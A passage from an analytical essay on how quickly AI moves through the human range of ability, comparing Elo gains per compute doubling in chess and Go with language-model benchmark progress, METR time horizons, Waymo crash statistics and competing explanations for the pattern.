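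The value of 60 Elo points has some support. In her 2013 report, Grace quotes it as folklore from computer chess forums for doubling a processor's speed, and she estimates 30 to 60 points for doubling the number of machines. She also describes 1970s experiments in which the programmer Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other. Searching one move deeper added about 200 points between 1400 and 2000 Elo, and less above 2000. By another estimate, searching one move deeper requires six times the speed, or 2.58 doublings, so each doubling added about 77 points in the 1400 to 2000 range.

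Neil Thompson and colleagues compared 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. That works out to 73 points per doubling (242 × log₁₀ 2). They also quote the Deep Blue team's planning figure of 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling.

| Elo points per doubling | Basis | Doublings needed for 1,500 points | Years at one doubling per 18–24 months | Years at fivefold growth a year |
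|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Low end of Grace's estimate for extra machines | 50 | 75–100 | 22 |
| 60 | Deep Blue team, chess forums | 25 | 38–50 | 11 |
| 73 | Thompson and colleagues, chess | 21 | 31–41 | 9 |
| 150 | Jones, Hex | 10 | 15–20 | 4 |

The Hex figure is for computation during training, while the chess figures are for computation during play. More of one kind can partly make up for less of the other. Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much computation per game.

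We can check the chess estimate against history. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power of chess programs grew by 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months. At 73 points per doubling, programs would gain 34 points a year and take 44 years to gain the 1,500 points. They actually gained 37.6 points a year, and at that rate 1,500 points takes 40 years.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because programmers were also finding better algorithms. Since algorithms and computing power improved together, comparing old and new programs overstates the contribution of computing power. Grace thinks hardware accounts for about half of the progress in chess, though she calls the estimates very noisy. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a more direct test, in which different versions of Stockfish played each other with different amounts of thinking time.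 It attributes 30–50% of recent progress to computing power and the rest to algorithms. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer. On that evidence, better programming alone could have produced a program that strong several years before Deep Blue.

To allow for this, add *a*, the points per year that come from better algorithms:

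*T* = *G* / (*e* × *d* + *a*).

By Grace's figures, programs gained 50 points a year, half of it from hardware. If computing power doubles every two years and each doubling is worth 50 points, hardware supplies 25 points a year and algorithmic progress, *a*, supplies the other 25. At that rate, the 1,500 points take 30 years. If computing power grew fivefold a year and *a* stayed the same, programs would gain 141 points a year and need about 11 years. More researchers, or AI that helped with the research, could also raise *a*.

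AlphaGo shows that a sudden increase in effort can speed up progress. When Grace surveyed Go programs in 2013, individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of them, and the programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. DeepMind then applied a company's resources to the problem. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. They also found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points in Go, about the same as in chess.

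A team that entered Go with a thousand times its rivals' computing power and no new ideas would gain about 740 points at once. Go programs had been improving by an average of 84 points a year, so this would look like nine years of progress. AlphaGo did have new ideas, but srconstantin reports an argument by Miles Brundage that it was not that surprising given its hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo's rise was fast, as Alexander said, but it is weak evidence that the human range in Go is narrow.

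The number of decades that past programs took therefore shouldn't be applied directly to a field where effort grows faster. The number of doublings is a better guide, but it depends on the task and the method. Grace suggested in 2015 that the algorithms people use to think might improve much more with size than chess programs do. Her rough calculation starts from a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average, so doubling a brain's size is an increase of about 7 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. That should go with a gain in intelligence of roughly 2 standard deviations, which she estimated was worth about 300 Elo points.

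At that rate, the 1,500 points would take only five doublings, or 7.5 to 10 years at the old pace and about two years with fivefold growth. Grace calls every correlation in the calculation problematic. With the correlation of 0.24 that Pietschnig and colleagues found, the 300 points per doubling would fall to about 220. The larger problem is that a correlation among people doesn't show what doubling the size of one person's brain would do, let alone doubling the size of an AI.

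## How fast language models have moved through the human range

Language models learn to predict text and can then answer questions, solve problems and write programs. On several tests that people also take, the models have gone from far below experts to expert level or higher in a year or two. In July 2026, Margondai, Rader and colleagues reviewed much of the evidence in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. *ALE-Bench* (2025) adds programming contests in which a model can be ranked among human entrants.

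| Task | Near the bottom or middle of the range | Near the top, or at expert level | Time between | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | Early 2023: little better than guessing | December 2024: above the average expert | Under 2 years | Fixed answer key, with an outside audit |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Before July 2024: above the median contestant | July 2025: gold-medal standard | Over 1 year | Official certification in 2025 |
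| AtCoder programming contests | By mid-2025: top 22% on average | No date | Unknown | Contest scoring |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Still below the average attempt at the end of 2025 | No date | Unknown | ARC Prize Foundation |

### From guessing to gold medals

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for PhDs in these subjects wrote the questions. Others with the same training averaged 65% in their own field, or 74% if we leave out mistakes they recognised themselves. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing. The best model scored 39% when GPQA came out late that year, and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024. Guessing requires no knowledge, so it is a reasonable bottom for the human range. Models went from near that level to well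 above the average expert in less than two years.

The top of the range is less clear, because the best specialist would presumably beat the average one. Developers also usually report scores on a subset of the questions called Diamond, so o3 and the experts didn't take exactly the same test. The research group Epoch AI audited that subset and found most of its questions valid. Since o3 was nearly 14 points ahead of even the 74% figure, it had probably passed the typical expert.

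The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, and each country sends its best. About half of the contestants win medals, and about one in twelve wins gold. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, which earned a silver-medal standard and put them above the median contestant. But experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems ran for days. A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the contestants' time limit and scored 35, enough for gold. The problems were new, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

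The year between silver and gold covers only part of the human range. Most people couldn't solve any Olympiad problem, so a full crossing would start when AI first matched a weak student at school mathematics. The crossing was also unfinished in 2025, because a score of 35 is seven points short of the perfect score that the best contestants sometimes get.

Programming contests show how much a model's position can depend on the measure. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, sets problems where entrants compete to find the best answer they can, and nobody is expected to find the perfect one. On these problems, *ALE-Bench* found that OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a rating that would put a person in the top 11.8%, but its average performance put it only in the top 22.3%. *ALE-Bench* treats the average as more informative because the model's results were spread quite differently from those of people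 with similar ratings. The model could also try far more programs than a person has time for, but it still did worse in long contests, where people can work out more sophisticated solutions. Copying probably didn't inflate the scores much, since one of the contest organisers checked the twelve best AI-written programs and found none that closely resembled a human entry.

ARC-AGI-2 has better data on ordinary people. To solve each puzzle, you work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, and the median time was 2.2 minutes. The best models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025, although models had already passed the experts on GPQA. Margondai and colleagues report that the best commercial systems were still far below the human figure at the end of that year. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 2025 scores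 are evidence that progress on these puzzles started late rather than evidence of a lasting limit.

### One to two years, after discounts

Margondai and colleagues conclude that where AI has reached an expert baseline, it has repeatedly taken about one to two years to get there from well below. They excluded or discounted many results before making this estimate.

One reason was contamination, meaning that the test or its answers were in a model's training data. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. Models could identify the faulty file from the bug report alone far more often in the benchmark's own projects than in others, which suggests that they had memorized those projects. Some researchers estimate that leaked solutions and weak tests inflated SWE-bench scores severalfold. Answer keys also contain errors, which affect 6.5% of the questions in MMLU,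 a popular test of general knowledge.

Another reason was that many of the most striking results came from the companies that built the systems. Researchers connected with Microsoft reported that an AI system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But these cases are unusually hard, and the physicians were generalists who weren't allowed to search for information or ask colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show how the AI would do against specialists working normally.

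OpenAI's GDPval is a better test in some ways. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, and judged the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The best 2025 model did at least as well as the human expert on just under half of the tasks, though the judges often disagreed with one another. Performance roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models, and this trend is more informative than the level.

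The GPQA and 2025 Olympiad results are the strongest evidence after these caveats. But the one-to-two-year estimate starts at "well below expert", which may be far above a beginner. Like the records for games, it also covers only tasks where AI has already reached expert level, so it leaves out tasks where AI is still slowly crossing the human range.

### Compared with chess and Go

Programs took about 49 years to cross the human range in chess and over 30 in Go. Only the ImageNet crossing, at three or four years, was nearly as fast as that of language models. But a two-year crossing is still about 730 times as long as the one day in Alexander's fast forecast. While models were between guessing and expert level on GPQA, companies released several of them and people used them.

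Faster growth in effort could account for much of the difference from chess. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training compute for leading models grows by a factor of around 4.5 each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by roughly a factor of three each year. Together these increase *effective compute*, which counts more efficient methods as extra computing power, more than tenfold a year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training run multiply this by roughly another three. The total increase is more than thirtyfold a year, or about five doublings.

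Computing power for chess programs doubled about every 26 months, so 49 years contained about 23 doublings. At five doublings a year, the same growth would take less than five years. If better algorithms contributed as much as hardware did, there were about 45 effective doublings, which would take nine years. The comparison is rough, partly because the chess figures count computation during play and the language model figures mostly count training. Language models still moved through the human range on GPQA in less time than either estimate, so faster growth in effort may not fully explain their speed.

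### How METR measures a time horizon

Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can't measure further progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure based on the length of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model succeeds at half the time.

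METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks that a computer can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results.

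If the model's horizon is *h* and a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

1 / (1 + e^(*β* log₂(*t*/*h*))).

This is the Rasch model again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The number *β* determines how quickly the language model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average *β* of roughly 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A language model with a four-hour horizon would complete about 35% of eight-hour tasks and would be 80% reliable only on tasks of about 50 minutes.

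In some results, success rates fall more steeply as tasks get longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that succeed half the time on 2.5-hour tasks and less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. A *β* of 0.6 would give 40% on the four-hour tasks.

### Competing doubling times

METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 3.5 hours for GPT-5, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The last estimate had a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12 hours. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so these values are approximate.

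The speed of the trend depends on when you start measuring. METR finds a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, but only 89 days from 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about ten times a year, compared with about three before 2024. It forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

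| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to get from one hour to a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.9 years |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.9 years |
| *METR Time Horizons* | about 110 days | 10 times | 1.6 years |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.3 years |

The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of this change came from lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models.

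By May 2026, the revised set had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models. On May 8th METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Finding a model's horizon requires tasks long enough for it to fail about half the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

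METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which matches growth of ten times a year. But most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, so a horizon of a week is much less certain than one of an hour.

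Even a steady doubling time wouldn't mean that AI was improving steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of this easy stretch, so some of the fast growth that followed may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will master longer tasks.

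### Why a horizon is not a place in the human range

A time horizon doesn't measure how many people a model can beat. METR combines the times of the professionals who complete a task into one number, which removes the differences between people that the human range is meant to describe. We also can't match a two-hour horizon to a person who can do two hours of work. A beginner might never finish a programming task that takes a professional ten minutes, and that same professional can usually finish a two-week project if given two weeks. The horizon isn't the time an AI spends on a task either, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

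Whether a person or a model does better can also depend on how much time they have. RE-Bench, which supplies some of METR's tasks, tests machine-learning research skills. In 2025 results that Margondai and colleagues cite, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

Horizons may also be shortest on tasks that most people find easy. In a 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, METR found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen or a web browser, which far more people can do than competition mathematics. Horizons also grew at different rates, doubling about every three months for competition mathematics and about every twenty months for Tesla's self-driving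 system.

A model that has surpassed the experts may have no measurable time horizon. METR found that the best models did about as well on the long GPQA questions as on the short ones. A curve fitted to such results is nearly flat, so the horizon, the point where the curve crosses 50%, means very little.

### Work without an answer key

METR's original tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model at the time had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of those tasks.

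OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often the company's AI agents succeeded at internal research tasks. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks, with *β* at 0.6, the agents' horizon doubled about every three to four months. That growth rate is close to METR's, but the horizon is much shorter. OpenAI's agents still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR's latest chart shows a horizon of about a week for the best models.

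The investor and author Ramez Naam thinks the growth rates differ too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. According to Faisal, Naam puts OpenAI's horizon at about 16 minutes, and the estimate extrapolated from METR's chart is 41 times higher.

Differences between kinds of work may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its trained models. When agents fail that often at some kinds of work, their overall success rate can double and still be well below 80%.

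People have also judged models' work by professional standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees. On physical tasks, AI may not have reached the bottom of the human range. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, most of which an ordinary adult could presumably do.

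METR's November update included a task much closer to open-ended research, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models had improved, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how long models will take to move through the rest of the human range.

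## Explanations on which both sides could be right

Human brains could be nearly alike and AI could still take decades to get from beginner to champion, if something other than brain design determines how long that takes. Grace suggested that harmful mutations make people differ in ability, whether or not brains are hard to improve. Alexander thought this left too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* he tried three other explanations, and people trying to understand language models have since added more. A forecaster mainly needs to know whether each explanation would also apply to a more general system, meaning an AI that can do most mental work and learn new tasks.

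### A calculator built inside a game

People may differ so much at chess because brains evolved for other things. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks, and it manages only a few operations per second, however fast the computer is. A weak chess player may likewise be using a powerful brain inefficiently. Anyone who catches a ball is solving hard equations without noticing, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Strong players may have found a way to use more of the brain's power, which would fit chess masters' reports of just "seeing" patterns on the board.

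On this account, two very similar brains can differ greatly in chess skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner uses 1% of the brain's power and a champion uses 50%. A program that uses its hardware fully would then need 50 times as much computing power, or about 5.6 doublings, to go from beginner to champion. That takes about 11 years if computing power doubles every two years, and about two and a half years if it grows fivefold a year.

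Seeing and moving should be different, because everyone uses the brain's full power for them. AI might take a long time to match the worst human at such tasks, but it should pass the best one soon afterwards. Physics is probably more like chess, so a general system could still take years to get from an average student's level to Einstein's.

Alexander gave up on this explanation because of driving, which depends on recognising objects and coordinating movement. In 2017, it seemed to him that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while at a level between the worst human drivers and the best.

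### Driving since 2017

Self-driving cars are probably better than the average driver in the places where they operate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, compared driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, with human drivers in four cities. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and the human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

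ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains how the researchers made the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers comparable. Companies have to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers started with 736 incidents involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

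Waymo's own figures are more favorable. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works.

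None of this shows that the cars are better than the best drivers. Waymo estimates that a person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime. At the institute's rates, an average driver would have about 3.5 crashes over that distance and a Waymo car about 1.1. Some people never crash, but even if everyone drove equally well, about 3% would never crash by luck alone. It is therefore hard to tell from crash records who the best drivers are or whether a machine has passed them.

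Cars took at least several years to get from the level Alexander described to better than average, so driving still counts against his explanation, though perhaps less than he thought. One of his commenters pointed out that chess programmers could rely on computers getting faster, while engineers working on cars could not.

### Uneven skills

Alexander also suggested that the cars looked like mediocre human drivers only on average, and that no human driver had their mix of skills. They had split-second reflexes and never got lost, but he thought they coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. Chess programs were also uneven. For years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people could still exploit programs with "anti-computer" strategies, and teams of a human and a computer could beat either alone.

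Waymo's cars still handle some situations poorly. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how the cars handled construction sites, according to *Data* (2026), a news report on the company's record in Arizona.

The AtCoder programming contests in *ALE-Bench* offer one measure of this unevenness. OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked much higher among human contestants by its rating than by its average performance. AtCoder's rating formula rewards high scores without penalising low ones, partly so that people don't avoid contests they expect to do badly in. A contestant can therefore get a high rating from a few excellent results despite many poor ones. The model reached a performance of 2400, an outstanding result, in 5.0% of contests, compared with 4.0% for people with similar ratings. But it reached 1600 in only 32.5% of contests, compared with 56.2%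 for those people. People rated between 1600 and 1700 reached 1600 about as often as the model did.

Contest length also made a difference. ALE-Agent, a system Sakana AI built on top of a Google model, averaged 2285 in contests lasting about four hours and 1474 in those lasting a week or more. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because the agent had only four hours in both kinds of contest while people had the full time.

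In December 2025 a later version of ALE-Agent beat all 804 human entrants in a four-hour contest. However, Sakana AI calculated that the agent's record across contests would rank it only 66th among active users. Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem, thought people were still better at the part that required insight from experiments. The agent made up for this with a huge number of attempts, calling language models 4,773 times. *KAPSO* (2026) describes a rival agent with a slightly better average and notes that ALE-Agent had one very high score that it did not repeat in similar contests.

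By the middle of 2026, AI's strengths outweighed these weaknesses. An OpenAI system came second in one division of AtCoder's 2025 world finals and won both divisions a year later. It won even though the organisers had chosen a problem for one division that was meant to suit people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 points in the other division, where the best human scored 4,300. In *ALE-Bench*, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rated above only about a fifth of regular contestants. So AI went from near the bottom of this range to above the top in about two years, although the OpenAI system could spend hours on its answers and GPT-4o had no chance to refine its programs.

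Alexander still found it surprising that AI's very good and very bad skills so often average out within the human range. It would be less surprising if AI mastered the skills at different times. Suppose a task needs ten equally important skills, and AI starts crossing the human range on a new one every two years, taking one year each time. The first crossing starts in year 0 and the last ends in year 19. If being better than the best human at one skill brings no extra benefit, AI's average stays within the human range for 19 years.

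How AI overtakes the best people at a task depends on how the task combines skills. When strengths can make up for weaknesses, as they did at AtCoder, AI passes the best people before its weakest skill has caught up. Other work requires every skill, so performance can jump suddenly when the weakest one improves. An agent that does nine steps of a job perfectly but succeeds at the tenth only 10% of the time will finish 10% of its jobs. If its developers raise its success rate on the tenth step to 95%, it will finish 95% of them.

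Some professional work may be like this. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long tasks from 55 sub-industries. The top agent passed 45.9% of the tasks but averaged a score of 77.4%, so it probably got much of the way through many of those it failed. A general system held back by a few such gaps could look mediocre for years and then improve very quickly.

### Whales

Alexander thought the explanation that fitted all the data was that people really do differ enormously in intelligence. He invented a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far ahead of the chimp, but most of the scale lies between the idiot and Einstein. If AI gained four points a year, it would reach the chimp's score in five years, the village idiot's seven and a half years later, and Einstein's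 37 and a half years after that.

He compares this with animal size. Two kinds of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do, so most of the variation among animals is variation among whales. Once evolution had found a body plan that could grow and a place where growth was useful, size increased very quickly. The same might be true of brainpower in humans.

The analogy works only if we compare sizes by subtracting them. By ratio, the variation among whales is tiny, since one kind of blue whale weighs at most a few times as much as another, while an elephant weighs more than a billion billion times as much as a bacterium. Alexander also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimps. The smallest and largest human brains differ by 450 cubic centimetres, nearly as much as the 550 between the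 smallest human brain and the largest chimp brain. But brain size is only weakly related to test scores among people, so these figures are weak evidence of how widely human intelligence varies.

Alexander's good news about AI was that steady progress would take a long time to cross such a wide range, in "common sense" or political skill as much as in chess. His bad news was that if evolution produced so much extra intelligence in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admitted that AI in 2017 wasn't easy to scale up, since a better chess engine or self-driving car took a lot of work, but he thought it might become so after some critical mass.

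Language models fit his bad news better than chess engines did, because developers have improved them largely by adding computing power and data. But the bomb comparison is still too optimistic, because doubling a bomb's fuel roughly doubles the explosion, while in the board game Hex each additional 500 Elo points took ten times as much computation.

A wide human range fits less well with how long AI has taken to cross it. If most of the distance lay inside the human range and progress were steady, AI would spend most of its time there. Image classifiers spent far longer below the human range than inside it. Programs that handle language existed for decades before any could do better than guessing on GPQA, and models soon afterwards passed the average expert. Rapidly growing effort could explain this even if the range is wide, because AI would cover the later part of the distance faster.

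### Contests worth holding

Several of Alexander's commenters thought the puzzle came from the choice of tasks. In their view, people compare themselves with machines only at tasks where both have a chance, and not at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. One commenter, Kaj Sotala, pointed out that "computer" used to be a job until machines quickly took it over.

Another commenter objected that this explains why people and machines are at similar levels on the tasks we compare, but not why machines take so long to cross the human range. A third replied that the two are connected, since at any given time AI is more likely to be inside the human range on tasks where that range is wide.

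This effect can be large. Suppose AI takes one year to cross the human range on half of all tasks and 40 years on the other half, and the crossings start at random dates. A researcher who looks at the tasks where AI is currently within the human range will find that about 98% of them (40 out of every 41) are slow. The average crossing time in this sample is 39 years, compared with 20.5 years for all tasks.

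So the historical record may make slow crossings look more typical than they are. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because correcting for it would require a representative sample of tasks, and as Sotala noted, nobody has a good definition of a task. But selection can't be the full explanation, because people also choose tests for language models that current models can partly pass, and AI still crossed much of the human range on several of those in a year or two.

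Selection doesn't settle the question for a general system. Such a system would have to master the slow tasks as well as the fast ones, so the slowest essential task would determine how fast it progresses.

### Learning from what people wrote

A commenter in 2017 argued that chess programs had progressed slowly because programmers gave them human rules of thumb for judging positions, so they played roughly like humans. A similar explanation has become popular for language models, since they learn from text that people wrote. Developers can collect huge amounts of ordinary writing from the web, and a model trained on it soon writes about as well as its sources. Improving further takes examples from experts, which are scarce. If everyone wrote the same amount, people more than 3 standard deviations above the mean would have written only about 0.14% of the text, and no one has written any text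 at a level above the best human.

On this view, models should rise quickly to human level and then slow down because they run short of good data. The slowdown would happen even if the village idiot and Einstein were very close together on the scale of intelligence. A system that learned mainly from its own experience should not slow down at that point. AlphaZero, for example, used no human games and went straight past the human range.

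The usual reply is that measured trends show no slowdown at human level. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, and Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, shows no recent slowdown.

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

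The score hardly moved in the first year, but it has since risen by about 16 points a year. The flat year could be the slowdown that the imitation explanation predicts, and developers could then have overcome it with reinforcement learning. It could also be noise, since the margin of error for GPT-4 alone is 120.8 to 130.1.

People who favour the imitation explanation reply that they are comparing a single training run, which takes a network from random output to roughly human level in months, with later improvements, which each need new research. Their critics respond that performance has kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of computing power, and that this trend did not change at human level. The two sides largely agree about the growth rates but disagree about which period to compare them with.

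A better test is to compare kinds of work. If expert examples are the bottleneck, models should surpass experts soonest in work that a computer can score, because they can learn it by trial and error. Programming contests fit this prediction. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's result in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, rose from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025. Progress has been slower in work that needs human judges, such as designing AI evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. A general system would therefore cross the gap quickly if it could get reliable feedback on most kinds of work, but nobody has yet shown how to provide that feedback.

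### Knowledge in place of reasoning

A related explanation is that models make up for mediocre reasoning with vast knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve many kinds of problems. If knowledge raises scores more slowly than better reasoning would, models will take longer to cross the human range than the narrow-range argument implies. The argument could still be right about reasoning, and in that case a developer who found a way to improve reasoning directly might see a sudden jump.

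The main evidence is that people learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do. A person gets much better at chess or Go over a thousand games, while AlphaZero played millions.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, tested whether AI agents learn from their own work on a problem. They compared the agents with a very simple strategy, which is to start afresh many times and keep the best result. Suppose one group makes *n* independent attempts and another makes *m*. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first group has it with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). Its odds are *n* to *m*, which gives it an Elo lead of

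400 log₁₀(*n*/*m*).

Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth 400 points. An agent that learns as it works should gain more than that from ten times as much computation.

Several agents did at first, but in the combined results for fourteen problems, all four fell below 400 points per tenfold increase by the end of their longest sessions. Beyond a certain point, starting again worked better than continuing. On one problem, splitting the budget among three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than spending it all on one long session.

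People made much better use of extra time than the agents did. On a problem from a two-week AtCoder contest, the agents levelled off within a day, while the best human contestants kept improving for days and the top ten overtook the agents. The agents' ratings cover at most 72 hours, so any later comparison relies on extrapolation. Understanding AI reports that Psyho, the programmer who beat OpenAI's system in 2025, similarly guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the machine in the 2026 final, which lasted two days.

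These results support the idea that current AI is weak at learning from a small amount of experience, but they don't show that the weakness is hard to fix. Developers of game programs have had little reason to reduce the number of games their programs learn from, since self-play games are so easy to generate. The networks in these programs are also far smaller than language models, and larger networks tend to learn more from each example.

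It is also unclear whether reasoning and knowledge are separate. One of Alexander's commenters suggested that Einstein's advantage over an average person came from better "chunking", the grouping of details into larger concepts, rather than faster thinking. If that is right, much of what looks like Einstein's superior reasoning is a kind of knowledge, and developers may have no separate reasoning ability to improve in one step.

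### Years of practice

Training may also explain most of the gap between ordinary people and champions. The human range would then be wide mainly because few people practise any one task seriously.

Programmers improved early chess programs by hand, since the programs couldn't learn from practice. The decades these programs took to cross the human range therefore reflect how fast people learned to write chess programs and build computers. An AI that learns from practice can fit thousands of years of it into an afternoon, as AlphaZero did, so a general system that learned this way might cross the human range very quickly.

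Practice doesn't remove every gap. Waymo's driverless cars have done the equivalent of more than 300 human lifetimes of driving and still had trouble with freeway construction sites. Some work provides few chances to practise. For example, an AI can learn from many two-year medical trials at once, but it has to wait two years before it can use the results to design a better one.

### Which explanations predict a fast crossing

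Several of these explanations can be true together, and different ones may apply to different tasks.

| Explanation | Would a more general system cross quickly? | Evidence up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brains evolved for other tasks | Yes for seeing and moving, no for physics or mathematics | Driving counts against it: cars took years to get past the average driver |
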